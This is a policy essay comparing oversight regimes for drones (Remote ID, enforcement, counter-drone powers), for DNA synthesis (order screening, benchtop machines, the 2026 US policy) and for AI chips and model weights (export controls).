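Recreational drones of 250 grams or less are exempt from Remote ID, but businesses must use it whatever their drones weigh. People who build a drone at home do not have to build in Remote ID equipment, but they still need a Remote ID module or an approved area to fly it outdoors.

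The FAA had first proposed that each drone also report over the internet to a private company, which would store the data and pass it on when appropriate. About 53,000 people and organisations commented on the proposal. Many objected to the internet requirement, and others pointed out technical problems that the FAA admitted it had not foreseen. Airport managers worried that the cost would discourage people from complying, according to AAAE's *FAA Releases Long-Awaited UAS Remote ID Final Rule*. The FAA dropped the internet requirement, and its estimate of the rule's net cost over ten years fell from $582 million to $227 million.

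The cheaper system has a serious weakness: a receiver must be nearby to pick up the signal. A sensor company estimated the range at about three nautical miles in towns and seven in the country, according to ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study by an FAA-funded alliance of universities. *Three Take-Aways From the FAA's Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study* (McNabb, 2025) gives a reliable range of only a mile. If a drone flies over a prison with no receiver in range, investigators will have no record of its broadcast.

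### Privacy and the owner's name

Tyler Brennan, who owned a racing-drone shop, argued that Remote ID violated the Fourth Amendment because it amounted to constant government surveillance without a warrant. A federal appeals court in Washington unanimously rejected his challenge in July 2022. Judge Pillard (2022), in *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson*, reasoned that people who fly drones outdoors do so in public view and can rarely expect the location to stay private.

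She distinguished Remote ID from the tracking that the Supreme Court had restricted in earlier cases, in which police followed a suspect's car for 28 days or collected days of phone location records. People carry their phones almost everywhere, whereas recreational drone pilots made about seven flights a month, totaling 94 minutes, and the signal could be picked up only from a short distance. The FAA also had no plans to store the broadcasts, and a stranger who read one would see a serial number but no name.

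Brennan's best example was someone flying a drone low behind a garden fence, where neighbours could not see it. Pillard answered that because Brennan was challenging the whole rule, he had to show that it was unconstitutional in every case. She left open a later challenge by someone the government had tracked at home.

Her reasoning depended in part on the FAA keeping control of the names. The rule did not itself let police search the registry, and she noted that the agency would have to give public notice before opening it to them for purposes beyond aviation safety and security. The FAA has since built a lookup tool for police called DiSCVR. According to Autonomy Global's *DiSCVR*, an officer can enter a Remote ID number or draw a shape on a map to get the registered owner's name, telephone number and address. Officers can get direct access through the Department of Homeland Security (DHS),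 or ask DHS or the FAA to run the search.

The tool does not make the rule unconstitutional, since most of Pillard's reasons still apply. But a future challenger could cite a practice that she said was unauthorised without further steps, especially if police began storing broadcasts and searching them later.

The result also identifies the drone's owner, who may not be the person flying it. A gun's serial number has the same limitation, but Remote ID shows where the operator is at that moment.

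### The European version

The European Union's rules, which took effect at the end of 2020, use many of the same ideas, including the 80-joule figure. They differ most in how they treat cameras and older drones.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Recreational registration | Owners of drones heavier than 250 grams | Operators of drones of 250 grams or more, or of any drone with a camera that is not a toy |
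| Remote ID on new drones | Since 2022, with the same weight exemption for hobbyists | Since 2024, for most classes of drone above 250 grams |
| Older drones without it | Need a module or an approved area | Can usually fly without it, but heavier ones must stay away from people and built-up areas |
| Reporting over the internet | Dropped | Required in specially designated airspace |

European drones broadcast both the operator's registration number and the drone's serial number, which makes it easier to see who is responsible when several people own the same model or one person owns several drones. The camera rule reflects a privacy concern that a weight limit cannot address, because a 200-gram drone can film through a bedroom window as well as a heavier one.

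The EU was more lenient about drones already in use, sparing their owners the cost of a module but letting older drones fly without broadcasting Remote ID for as long as they last. Britain, which inherited the European system, lowered its main weight threshold to 100 grams in January 2026 and gave owners of many older drones until 2028 to add Remote ID.

### Delays and missing drones

American manufacturers and importers had to build in Remote ID from September 2022, and operators had to use it from September 2023. Days before the second deadline, the FAA announced that it would not strictly enforce the rule for six months, because it had a large backlog of applications for approved flying areas and Remote ID modules were hard to buy. When the extension ended in March 2024, *Drone Manufacturers Tested for Remote ID Compliance* (Wylie, 2024) reported that products from five of seven manufacturers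 had failed a compliance test by SkySafe. SkySafe sells drone-tracking data, so it had an interest in the subject, but the FAA's delay suggests that manufacturers were having difficulty.

Nobody has a good measure of compliance since then. In April 2025, half of the 415,095 commercial registrations and 31 percent of the 456,169 recreational ones listed Remote ID equipment. These figures come from the registry, so they don't measure the share of drones that were broadcasting, although McNabb treats them that way. Some owners may have had working equipment that they never listed, others may have stopped flying, and a hobbyist's single registration can cover several drones. The figures still suggest that many owners had not finished the paperwork a year after the rule took full effect.

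Jonathan Rupprecht, the lawyer who argued Brennan's case, checked a different register in December 2025. He looked at the entries for 7,459 drones from four makers, many of them large crop sprayers. According to Rupprecht Law, 4,630 had serial numbers that did not match built-in Remote ID, and only 18 of those listed a module instead, so about 62 percent appeared not to comply. Rupprecht chose the makers himself, and the result is weak evidence about hobbyists, but it suggests that owners seldom add equipment the manufacturer has left out. He thinks many owners assume that anything on sale must be legal, and he wants the FAA to check for Remote ID before it approves a model.

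Receivers cannot settle the question because they miss drones that do not broadcast. In the latest ASSURE study, DJI made more than 96 percent of the drones that receivers detected, but DroneXL (2026) cautions that the data came from only 64 sites. The drones that the receivers missed might disproportionately be home-built or from other makers. To find out, researchers would have to compare the broadcasts with radar or camera data from the same airspace.

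Many identifiable operators in the study flew higher than they should have. Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations* reports that 58 percent of operations exceeded the altitude limits on the FAA's maps, although some may have had separate permission. Making operators identifiable does not stop them from breaking the limits unless someone checks the identification data.

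### Police who had not heard of it

GAO's *Drones* (2024) found that state, local and tribal police agencies knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in investigations, and the FAA had few materials to teach them. The FAA was working on a way for police to look up drone owners, and DHS was developing an app to go with it, but neither agency had a timetable.

The FAA gave GAO documentation of its finished lookup tool, DiSCVR, in January 2026, five years after publishing the Remote ID rule, and demonstrated the tool to police at a conference in March. The Justice Department chose not to take part and had no direct access to the tool. DHS had expected to finish its own app by August 2025, but GAO still listed its recommendation on the app as open in 2026.

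Enforcement also became stricter that year. The FAA had usually educated careless operators, but in a bulletin of 21 January 2026, following an executive order by President Trump, it told staff to begin legal action whenever a drone flight endangered the public, broke airspace restrictions or furthered another crime. Zoldi's *Hammer and Nails* notes that flying without Remote ID now counts as breaking airspace restrictions. Managers need approval from the agency's chief lawyer to make an exception. A licensed pilot who shows poor judgment can generally expect to lose the licence as well as pay a fine.

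The maximum fine is $75,000 per violation, but there have been few cases. The FAA (2026) announced in February that it had fined operators between $1,771 and $36,770 for 18 operations from 2023 to 2025, and had suspended or revoked eight pilots' licences in 2025. The largest fine was for flying near aircraft that were fighting a wildfire. There were about 825,000 registrations in November 2025, or roughly 46,000 for each fine. Lawyers who know the agency doubt that it has enough staff to do much more.

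In April 2026 the FAA introduced a quicker procedure for minor first offences, partly to prepare for the men's football World Cup that summer. The operator receives a notice and has ten days to admit the violation, accept a reduced penalty and give up the right to appeal (Federal Register, 2026). The procedure does not cover serious cases such as armed drones. It may deter more violations than a higher maximum fine would, since people usually respond more to the chance of a penalty than to its size.

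### Telling the careless from the dangerous

Remote ID works best on people who mean no harm and can be found at a registered address, but an attacker can choose not to broadcast. A tourist flying over a festival may stop when an officer approaches, and a surveyor whose income depends on a licence has good reason to obey the rules. The same reasoning supports identity checks for users of AI models.

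Supporters of the rule answer that a drone's failure to broadcast is useful information. The FAA tells police that its lookup tool can help them rule out lawful, registered drones, leaving fewer to investigate. How well this works depends on how many ordinary owners comply. Suppose 200 drones fly near a stadium during a season and one belongs to an attacker who does not broadcast. If 95 percent of the others comply, police have to distinguish the attacker's drone from about 10 harmless ones that aren't broadcasting, compared with about 100 if only half comply.

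Police may also have only minutes to act. Most flights in the ASSURE study lasted less than 35 minutes, and a drone that isn't broadcasting Remote ID gives no clue to where its operator is. In December 2018, reports of drones closed London's Gatwick Airport on and off for more than a day and disrupted the journeys of about 140,000 people. Police never found the culprit, and they arrested a local couple who had nothing to do with it.

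### Geofencing and DJI's retreat

Until 2025, DJI's software kept many careless operators away from airports. The company had developed geofencing, which compares a drone's position with a map and stops the drone from entering restricted areas. Pilots with permission could unlock some of these areas. No American law required geofencing, but DJI sold so many drones that its choice affected most of the market. In the opening table's terms, geofencing was a control on the machine, and it worked without police or a registry.

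In January 2025 DJI replaced its geofencing barriers in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, as it had already done in much of Europe. It argued that operators should bear responsibility and that Remote ID now gave authorities a way to enforce the rules. The change came days after a drone hit a firefighting plane in Los Angeles.

DJI reasonably complained that the old system's maps did not always match the FAA's and sometimes stopped firefighters or inspectors who had permission to fly. But Brendan Schulman, its former head of policy, said the barriers had contributed significantly to safety, and ASSURE warned that removing them could lead to more flights in protected airspace. A warning still helps a pilot who did not know about the airport, but it does less to stop one who is curious and willing to take a chance. A fine issued months later comes too late to prevent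 a collision.

DJI's decision also showed the weakness of relying on a manufacturer to restrict flights voluntarily. A government that wants every drone to have a built-in block on flying near airports has to require it, keep the maps accurate and give authorised pilots a quick way to override the block.

### Stopping drones and banning foreign ones

Some operators ignore both warnings and fines, so governments have turned to stopping the drone itself by jamming its radio link, taking over its controls or destroying it. US law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down can be a serious federal crime, and jamming is also generally illegal. Congress gave limited exemptions to the Departments of Defense and Energy in 2016 and to the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice in 2018, but local police, who are usually the first to arrive, had none.

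That changed in December 2025, when Congress passed the Safer Skies Act as part of the annual defence bill. It allows trained state and local officers to detect drones and stop those that pose a credible threat to places such as stadiums, prisons and power stations. The government also awarded the states hosting World Cup matches $250 million for equipment. Officers can use these powers against an attacker whose drone does not broadcast Remote ID, but jamming can disrupt other signals, and a disabled drone may fall on the crowd. Remote ID makes officers less likely to bring down a television company's drone by mistake.

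The United States has also returned to producer control, but for different reasons: officials fear that Chinese drones could send data to Beijing and that the country depends too heavily on Chinese suppliers. On 22 December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which must approve radio equipment before companies can sell it, added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its list of security risks. New foreign models can no longer get approval. In January 2026 the commission granted an exemption until the start of 2027 to drones that the Pentagon had vetted and products with enough American content. DJI challenged the December listing in a federal appeals court in February.

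The ban does not apply to models that already had approval, so shops can keep selling them and owners can keep flying them. Wylie put the number of drones in use in the United States at nearly 3.5 million in 2024, and those drones will take years to wear out. The ban also does little about misuse, since a careless pilot is no safer with an American drone. It could even slow the spread of Remote ID if higher prices lead people to keep older drones longer.

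DroneLife, the trade site that McNabb edits, reports that Beijing planned a stricter rule, a citywide ban on private possession and storage of drones from 15 November 2026, and that owners were selling theirs beforehand. A possession ban removes drones that people already own, which no American drone rule has been designed to do, but it also ends harmless uses along with harmful ones.

### Cheap drones in war

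The war in Ukraine has shown how much damage cheap drones can do. Ukraine made about two million drones in 2024, many costing a few hundred dollars each, and both armies have used ordinary camera drones to find targets. In June 2025 Ukrainian agents hid 117 drones in lorries inside Russia and used them to attack bombers at several air bases. Armed groups were already using drones. Pillard's opinion mentions the Islamic State's converted commercial drones, a deadly attack on a military parade in Yemen and an attempt to kill the president of Venezuela.

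Most of this should not be counted as a failure of civil rules. Registration and Remote ID could not restrain an army, which has its own factories and legal authority to use force, and even a perfect American registry would not have changed any of these attacks. In war, identification can also endanger operators. In 2022 Ukrainian officials complained that Russian forces were using DJI's tracking system to locate drone operators, and soldiers on both sides have good reason to stop their drones from broadcasting identifying information.

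However, the FAA justified Remote ID partly on grounds of national security. It serves that aim by helping to sort lawful flights from suspicious ones, provided most owners comply. It does not prevent an attack by someone who builds or buys a drone for the purpose, and many more people have learned how to do that from the war.

Measures against military use have focused on restricting supply, and they have been widely evaded. DJI suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but resellers kept both armies supplied. China has required export licences for certain drones and parts since 2023. Chinese factories make most of the world's small drone motors and many of the other components, so the licence requirement may matter more to an army than any rule about operators, but the Chinese government decides whom to supply.

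## DNA synthesis, 2004 to 2026: from screening orders to screening inside the machine

Checks on synthetic DNA come before delivery, whereas American drone rules let almost anyone buy a drone and are meant to identify whoever flies it afterwards. Some DNA companies were screening orders years before any government asked them to.

DNA is a long molecule made of four chemical units called bases. Their order, or sequence, contains the instructions living things use to make proteins. DNA synthesis means building a molecule with a chosen sequence from chemicals instead of copying it from an organism. Scientists order the sequence they want on a company's website and receive the DNA by post. Laboratories use it to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and crops. Short single strands are called oligonucleotides, or oligos, while a gene is usually hundreds or thousands of bases long. Laws often refer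 to "nucleic acids", which include both DNA and its close relative RNA.

A virus's genome is also a sequence, and scientists have published the genomes of many dangerous viruses. In 2002 researchers at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made working poliovirus from synthetic DNA. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), one of the researchers, Eckard Wimmer, called the work a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons "without needing the real thing".

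### Why mail order was a good place to check

Governments could not recall the published genomes, but few laboratories could make long, accurate DNA themselves. Most ordered it from specialist companies, which could therefore act as gatekeepers. A DNA company can read the sequence before making it and knows who placed the order, whereas a pharmacist selling cold tablets cannot tell what a customer will do with them.

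George Church, a Harvard geneticist, circulated a plan in 2004 that contained most of the ideas governments have debated since. Companies would screen every order, the government would license synthesis machines and the chemicals they use, and a clearing house would look for related orders placed with different companies.

That December, Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law covered any virus with at least 85 percent of the smallpox sequence, which arguably included the virus used as the smallpox vaccine. DNA companies worried that filling an ordinary order could make them accomplices to a felony.

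In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a fragment of smallpox DNA, which was delivered to a house in London. The fragment was 78 base pairs long, out of about 185,000 in the genome, and scientists had helped make it as harmless as possible. But the story embarrassed the industry. That summer seven companies formed a consortium to agree on common checks, partly because they wanted sensible regulation in place before anything went wrong.

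In December 2006, a federal advisory board recommended requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screened orders. The White House adopted the idea more than 17 years later.

### What happens to an order

Sequence screening means checking an ordered sequence against known hazards before making it. Customer screening means checking that buyers are who they claim to be and have a legitimate purpose. Under the US health department's guidance of 2010, a company would do both:

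1. It confirms the customer's identity, checks foreign customers against sanctions lists, and looks for warning signs such as an unusual delivery arrangement.
2. Software compares the order with databases of known sequences.
3. If the closest match belongs to a regulated pathogen or toxin, the software flags the order.
4. An expert examines the match, and the company asks the customer what the DNA is for.
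5. The company fills the order or refuses it. If it cannot resolve its concerns, it contacts the FBI.
6. It keeps the records for eight years, which is how long prosecutors have to bring a case under the main biological weapons statute.

The software has to compare proteins as well as DNA, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. Cells read DNA in groups of three bases, and the reading can start at any of three positions on either of the two strands, so the software checks six possible translations.

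Most false alarms occur because dangerous bacteria and their harmless relatives need many of the same basic genes. The relatives are also harder to tell apart from a short fragment, because the software has fewer bases to compare. A harmless strand of 50 bases will almost never match a dangerous one by chance, since there are 4⁵⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible sequences of that length.

Earlier US guidance on screening DNA orders covered every sequence unique to a regulated organism. In September 2024, officials limited it to genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Under this narrower definition, software would flag fewer harmless orders but could miss a harmful gene that nobody had studied yet.

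Companies also disagree about what to screen for. According to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, they have drawn up their screening lists independently, so one company may fill an order that another would flag.

### Cheaper DNA, expensive experts

Falling prices make screening harder to afford because the software costs little to run, but the orders it flags need expensive expert review. Suppose the software flags one order in 50, and investigating each flagged order takes $150 of an expert's time. Review then costs an average of $3 an order, which is 0.3 percent of a $1,000 order but 5 percent of a $60 one.

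The industry argued about this cost in 2009. A group of German firms had drafted a code under which experts would examine worrying matches. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, instead proposed a fully automatic check against a preselected, continually updated list of worrying sequences, which was faster and cheaper but missed more. *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics pointed out that many firms already screened better than this, and the two companies withdrew their plan within months. In November they joined three others to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members agreed to have an expert review every order for a potential pathogen or toxin sequence.

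Voluntary screening then worked fairly well for several years. A 2015 report by the J. Craig Venter Institute found that companies widely followed the 2010 guidance. They had reputations to protect, and there were few enough of them to agree on standards.

But when the health department asked for comments in 2020, companies and other respondents said that screening had become a much larger share of the cost of making oligos. The number of suppliers has also grown. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 known providers worldwide, only a small fraction of which have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, but a company that doesn't screen can deliver faster and charge less.

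### What a benchtop machine changes

A benchtop synthesizer lets a laboratory make DNA itself instead of ordering it from a company. Unless the manufacturer has built in a check, nobody outside the laboratory sees the DNA sequence. Controls therefore have to apply to the machine, its buyer or the chemicals it uses, rather than to the seller of the DNA.

Oligo machines have existed for decades, but newer ones are easier to use. The standard account is *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* (Carter, Yassif and Isaac, 2023), based on interviews with more than 30 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation. In 2023 the machines could reliably make DNA up to 200 bases long. The report forecast that newer models would very likely make double-stranded DNA of 5,000 to 7,000 base pairs within two to five years (2025 to 2028), and might reach 10,000 within five to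 ten. Only a few viral genomes are shorter than 7,000 base pairs. Most are between 10,000 and 200,000, and bacterial genomes exceed a million.

Besides being limited in the length of DNA they can produce, the machines make errors, and automated systems have trouble joining pieces into longer ones. A person with all the right DNA would still need considerable skill to produce a working pathogen. But Carter and colleagues concluded that easy access to the longer pieces would remove one obstacle.

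Customers were expected to buy DNA synthesis machines for speed and confidentiality. A drug company may prefer not to tell a supplier which gene it is working on, but the same confidentiality would also suit a dishonest customer.

### Four ways to control the machine

The controls that policymakers have proposed all rely on manufacturers, which are much easier to find than individual users.

| Control | What the manufacturer must do | Main weakness |
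|---|---|---|
| Vetting buyers | Check the buyer's identity and purpose, and keep checking who uses the machine | An approved laboratory may have dozens of users |
| Screening each job | Build a machine that will not start until a check has cleared the sequence | Users may object to sharing sequences, and owners may tamper with the machine |
| Tracking resale | Keep records of each machine and approve new owners | Private sales may go unreported |
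| Restricting reagents | Supply the chemicals only to approved users | Some machines use chemicals that other companies sell |

Vetting buyers is the simplest option and fits how companies already sell expensive laboratory equipment. But a check at the time of sale doesn't cover a student who joins the laboratory three years later, so Carter and colleagues wanted manufacturers to keep verifying users.

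Screening each job is more ambitious. The machine can send the sequence to a remote service and wait for approval, which was the method they preferred. A remote service can update its list of hazards for every machine at once and keep the list away from users, but it needs a connection, and the laboratory has to trust the service with its plans. A check that runs entirely on the machine avoids both problems but puts the list inside equipment the user controls.

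Encryption may ease the conflict between screening and secrecy. SecureDNA, a free system that began at the MIT Media Lab in 2019, compares the customer's sequence with a list of hazards while both are encrypted. This keeps the customer's design private and prevents the customer from extracting the list. Screening software is more likely to work for DNA than for gun parts in a 3D printer, because scientists have already catalogued the genomes of known pathogens.

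Resale has received less attention. In response to the health department's 2022 draft guidance, several people commented that a manufacturer would have to track each machine throughout its life, and that the draft did not explain how. Laboratory equipment often outlasts the project that paid for it. When a university sells a surplus machine or a small company goes bankrupt, the manufacturer may never learn who the new owner is.

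Church's 2004 plan included reagents, the chemicals that a DNA synthesizer uses up. Restricting them is attractive because users must keep buying them, as drug makers must keep buying precursors. Restrictions could therefore affect machines that laboratories already own. They work best where a machine accepts only its manufacturer's sealed kits. If a machine runs on standard chemicals, a government would have to regulate all the suppliers, most of whose customers either don't use DNA synthesizers or pose no danger.

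### From guidance to a condition of funding

The US government relied on advice for 13 years to encourage screening, then tried to use its research budget. The health department replaced its 2010 guidance partly because benchtop machines had become increasingly common in laboratories (Federal Register, 2023).

| Policy | Legal force | Shortest sequence to screen for | Benchtop machines |
|---|---|---|---|
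| 2010 guidance | Voluntary | 200 base pairs, double-stranded DNA only | Not covered |
| 2023 guidance | Voluntary | 50 bases | Makers should vet buyers and build in screening |
| 2024 framework | Condition of federal research money | 200 bases, then 50 from October 2026 | Makers had to vet buyers, and screen sequences from October 2026 |
| 2026 policy | Condition of federal research money | 50 bases | New machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |

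The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) came out of President Biden's executive order on AI, because officials feared that AI would make biology easier to misuse. Federally funded researchers would have to buy from companies that declared that they screened orders, but no agency had a method for checking those declarations.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which left the framework's standing in doubt. The purchasing rule was due to start on 26 April. On 5 May, Trump gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework and until November to produce a strategy for research that receives no federal money, but they missed both deadlines.

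Epstein and colleagues heard from researchers whom the delay had left unsure which rules applied. The 2024 framework had superseded the 2023 guidance without formally cancelling it, and now the framework was no longer in effect. Some researchers concluded that the 2023 guidance applied again, while others thought no guidance did.

### The November 2026 policy

The replacement, NSTM-6, appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the government will phase it in until October 2027. After that, anyone doing life-sciences research with federal money must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from "Adherent Suppliers".

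The biggest change is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the services that screen orders. It will also set the standards and maintain the list of dangerous sequences. Suppliers must send every order of 50 bases or more to a service that NIST has verified. They must also verify customers and keep records for at least eight years. The health department will publish the list of approved suppliers, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains.

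New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, although NIST can approve limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules may lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The violation can also count against the whole university, so universities have a strong reason to supervise purchases.

The rule does not cover machines that laboratories already have. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries that someone could misuse them, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science*'s reporting. The policy encourages, but does not require, manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines. Most machines made before 2023 produced only short DNA, so the machines now in laboratories may be less dangerous than those that would be there after several more years of sales. That is a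 good reason to apply the rule before machines that make longer DNA become common.

Another weakness is that NIST's duties depend on available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will have enough for so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but expects it to create a lot of work for each institution's biosafety staff.

The policy still doesn't cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who don't take federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25 percent of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. Suppliers that have customers with and without federal funding may find it simplest to screen everyone, but a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to.

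### How well screening works

Since 2024 researchers have tested both companies and software. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Esvelt ordered DNA related to the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, disguising the orders to see whether ordinary screening would catch them. Thirty-six companies, including 12 IGSC members, were willing to supply it.

The IGSC called the study misleading. It said its members had screened the orders correctly and knew the customer was connected with well-known MIT laboratories. This is a reasonable defence for a company that noticed the sequence, checked the customer and decided the order was legitimate, but not for one that missed the sequence. To tell which companies had missed it, researchers would have to record which ones raised questions, or repeat the test with a customer who had no established reputation.

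In the same year, Kane and Parker interviewed people at 18 companies. All the companies treated an order as potentially dangerous until they had checked it, but the sensitivity of their software and the way they monitored it varied a lot. Kane and Parker blamed this variation on the lack of common oversight.

AI created a new problem for the software because most screening tools look for similarity to known sequences, and AI design programs can propose proteins that may work like a known toxin but have a quite different sequence. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft, several DNA companies and other organisations published a test of four screening tools. They used AI to design tens of thousands of variants of 72 proteins of concern and ran the sequences through the tools, without making any of the proteins.

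The tools could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences. The team privately told the developers, who wrote a fix before the results became public. Epstein and colleagues report that the updated software flagged all but 3 percent. That figure is for the variants that computer models rated most likely to work, so it is less informative about the rest. Nobody made the proteins, so it is also unclear how many of the missed ones would have been harmful.

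Microsoft's Horvitz, who had also worked on the first test, examined shorter pieces of redesigned proteins in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026). Two of the four repaired tools could already detect fragments of only 50 bases robustly, and upgrades improved the others. Horvitz still thought the field urgently needed methods that did not depend on comparing sequences. One possible aid is Google DeepMind's prototype watermark, which is hidden in proteins that its AI designs (NTI, *Innovation Enables Responsibility*). Watermarking can identify only designs from developers who choose to use it.

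The software tests are encouraging because developers repaired the flaw within months. But the tests don't show how companies handle flagged orders or how many companies use the repaired tools. NIST's planned tests of suppliers should provide better evidence, if the agency gets the money to run them.

### Congress, the states and Europe

Only Congress can extend the federal rules to the whole American market. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741. It would require every company selling synthetic nucleic acids or benchtop machines in the United States to screen orders and verify buyers of dangerous sequences. The House has a related bill, H.R. 10197. Neither had become law by mid-November, when NTI urged the sponsors to combine them and aim for passage early in the next Congress. Unpassed bills lapse when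 a Congress ends in January, so the sponsors would have to introduce the combined version as a new bill.

States have mostly promoted screening through their own purchasing. A 2022 California law requires the California State University to adopt guidance on buying from companies that screen, and asks the University of California to do the same. The University of California now recommends suppliers that meet the IGSC's criteria, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Nucleic Acid Synthesis Policies*. A Maryland bill would have fined uncertified suppliers up to $1,000 a day, but its sponsors withdrew it in 2021 after a business group objected to a patchwork of state rules.

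More recent state bills would also cover private buyers. Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced one in New York in January 2025, and Marc Berman introduced another, AB 1864, in California in February 2026. AB 1864 concerns manufacturers and providers of gene synthesis equipment.

The European Union may adopt a general screening law before the United States. The Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would make screening compulsory for businesses that sell synthetic nucleic acids or benchtop machines in the EU. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk, and penalties could reach 5 percent of a company's annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027 (*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, 2026).

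Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024 that covers suppliers, resellers, machine makers and users. It is stricter than the American guidance in some details. For example, suppliers should ask customers to update their information every 18 months. But Britain has not made research funding depend on following the guidance, so a supplier that ignores it loses nothing. A New Zealand bill that would make screening compulsory stalled because of an argument over its rules on genetically modified organisms.

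### Should screening be compulsory?

Many in the industry want a law that makes screening mandatory. Companies that screen pay for experts and turn away some business, which gives competitors who skip the checks an advantage. A rule for everyone would end that advantage. Large American companies such as Twist and Ginkgo have endorsed screening bills. In June 2026, scientists and leaders of AI companies joined critics of the AI industry in an open letter, reproduced by HEAL Security, that called for mandatory screening and record-keeping.

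Large companies may also support a law out of self-interest, since they can afford compliance staff and a start-up with five employees may not be able to. Free screening software reduces the burden, but somebody still has to investigate the flagged orders. A government could help by maintaining one clear list of dangerous sequences, which companies have wanted for years and NIST now has to produce.

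Foreign supply is harder to control. American customers buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins argue that foreign companies would adopt screening to keep those customers, and that an American law could therefore reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. Some Chinese companies, including BGI, already belong to the IGSC, although China has no national screening policy. Synthesizers are also spreading. In 2026 the French manufacturer DNA Script arranged to sell its machines across India through a local distributor (SelectScience's *DNA Script expands on-demand DNA synthesis in India*).

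Half of the orders do not necessarily carry half of the risk, however, because honest customers choose a supplier for price and quality, while a dangerous one may look for a supplier that does not screen. Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this field, wants more than 80 percent of companies to screen by 2030, and 90 percent of providers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80 percent of companies screened and 90 percent of those did so effectively, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would meet effective screening 72 percent of the time, so leakage would be 28 percent. It would be much higher for a buyer who knew which companies to choose.

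For this reason, Monrad and colleagues also want enough secrecy that nobody can easily tell which suppliers are lax. This is hard to reconcile with the new American policy, under which researchers need a public list of approved suppliers to know where they may buy. A law covering every supplier would reduce the conflict, because every legal American supplier would then be on the list.

Confidentiality also matters more under the new policy. In 2010 officials advised suppliers to contact the FBI only when they could not resolve a concern with the customer. Screening services will now report flagged orders directly to federal authorities, so a false alarm may disclose part of a company's unpublished research. Direct reporting could reveal a pattern across several suppliers, as Church wanted in 2004, but only if officials have time to read the reports and the list is narrow enough to keep the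 number of reports manageable.

Sceptics doubt that these measures prevent much harm. Some argue that the hardest part of making a pathogen is practical skill, which screening does not restrict, and that universities already supervise the people who have it. Epstein and colleagues reply that the number of skilled people will probably grow, and that AI models may reduce the expertise required. No such attack has happened, so neither side has data to settle the question. A general requirement seems worthwhile even if it stops very few attempts, because the automatic part of screening costs very little and a pandemic could kill a great many people.

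Screening would still leave other ways to obtain or alter a pathogen, many of which do not involve synthetic DNA. Gronvall supports screening but would spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

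## AI models, 2022 to 2026: controls on chips, developers, model access and users

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can check each request before answering it, as a DNA company checks an order before filling it. It can also close a customer's account. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that make it work, anyone can download them and run a copy that nobody monitors.

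Running a copy is cheap, but training a leading model still takes many thousands of specialised chips. American policy therefore started with the chips.

### Chips and the data centres that rent them out

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export the fastest AI chips to China, and it normally refused applications. The chips seemed easy to control because Nvidia designed most of them, one Taiwanese company manufactured nearly all of Nvidia's, and each chip had to be physically shipped across a border.

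The first rule covered a chip only if it reached two limits, one for computing speed and one for how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both. By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 600. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, closed this gap a year later by dropping the data-exchange test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It also began requiring licences for sales to Chinese companies' operations in other countries. The bureau reminded exporters of that requirement in May 2026, Quartz (2026) reported, amid questions about whether Chinese AI companies were getting chips through countries such as Malaysia.

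In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a much broader measure, the AI diffusion rule. It sorted the world into three tiers, with few limits for close allies, caps on chips for most countries, and a ban for China, Russia and others under US arms embargoes. It also put model weights under export control for the first time, though it exempted open-weight models. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, companies could not send the weights of the largest models to the bottom tier. Only companies based in the top tier could store them elsewhere, and only in data centres that met strict security standards.

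The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which it said had stifled innovation. The Commerce Department did not formally repeal the rule until late 2026 (Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*).

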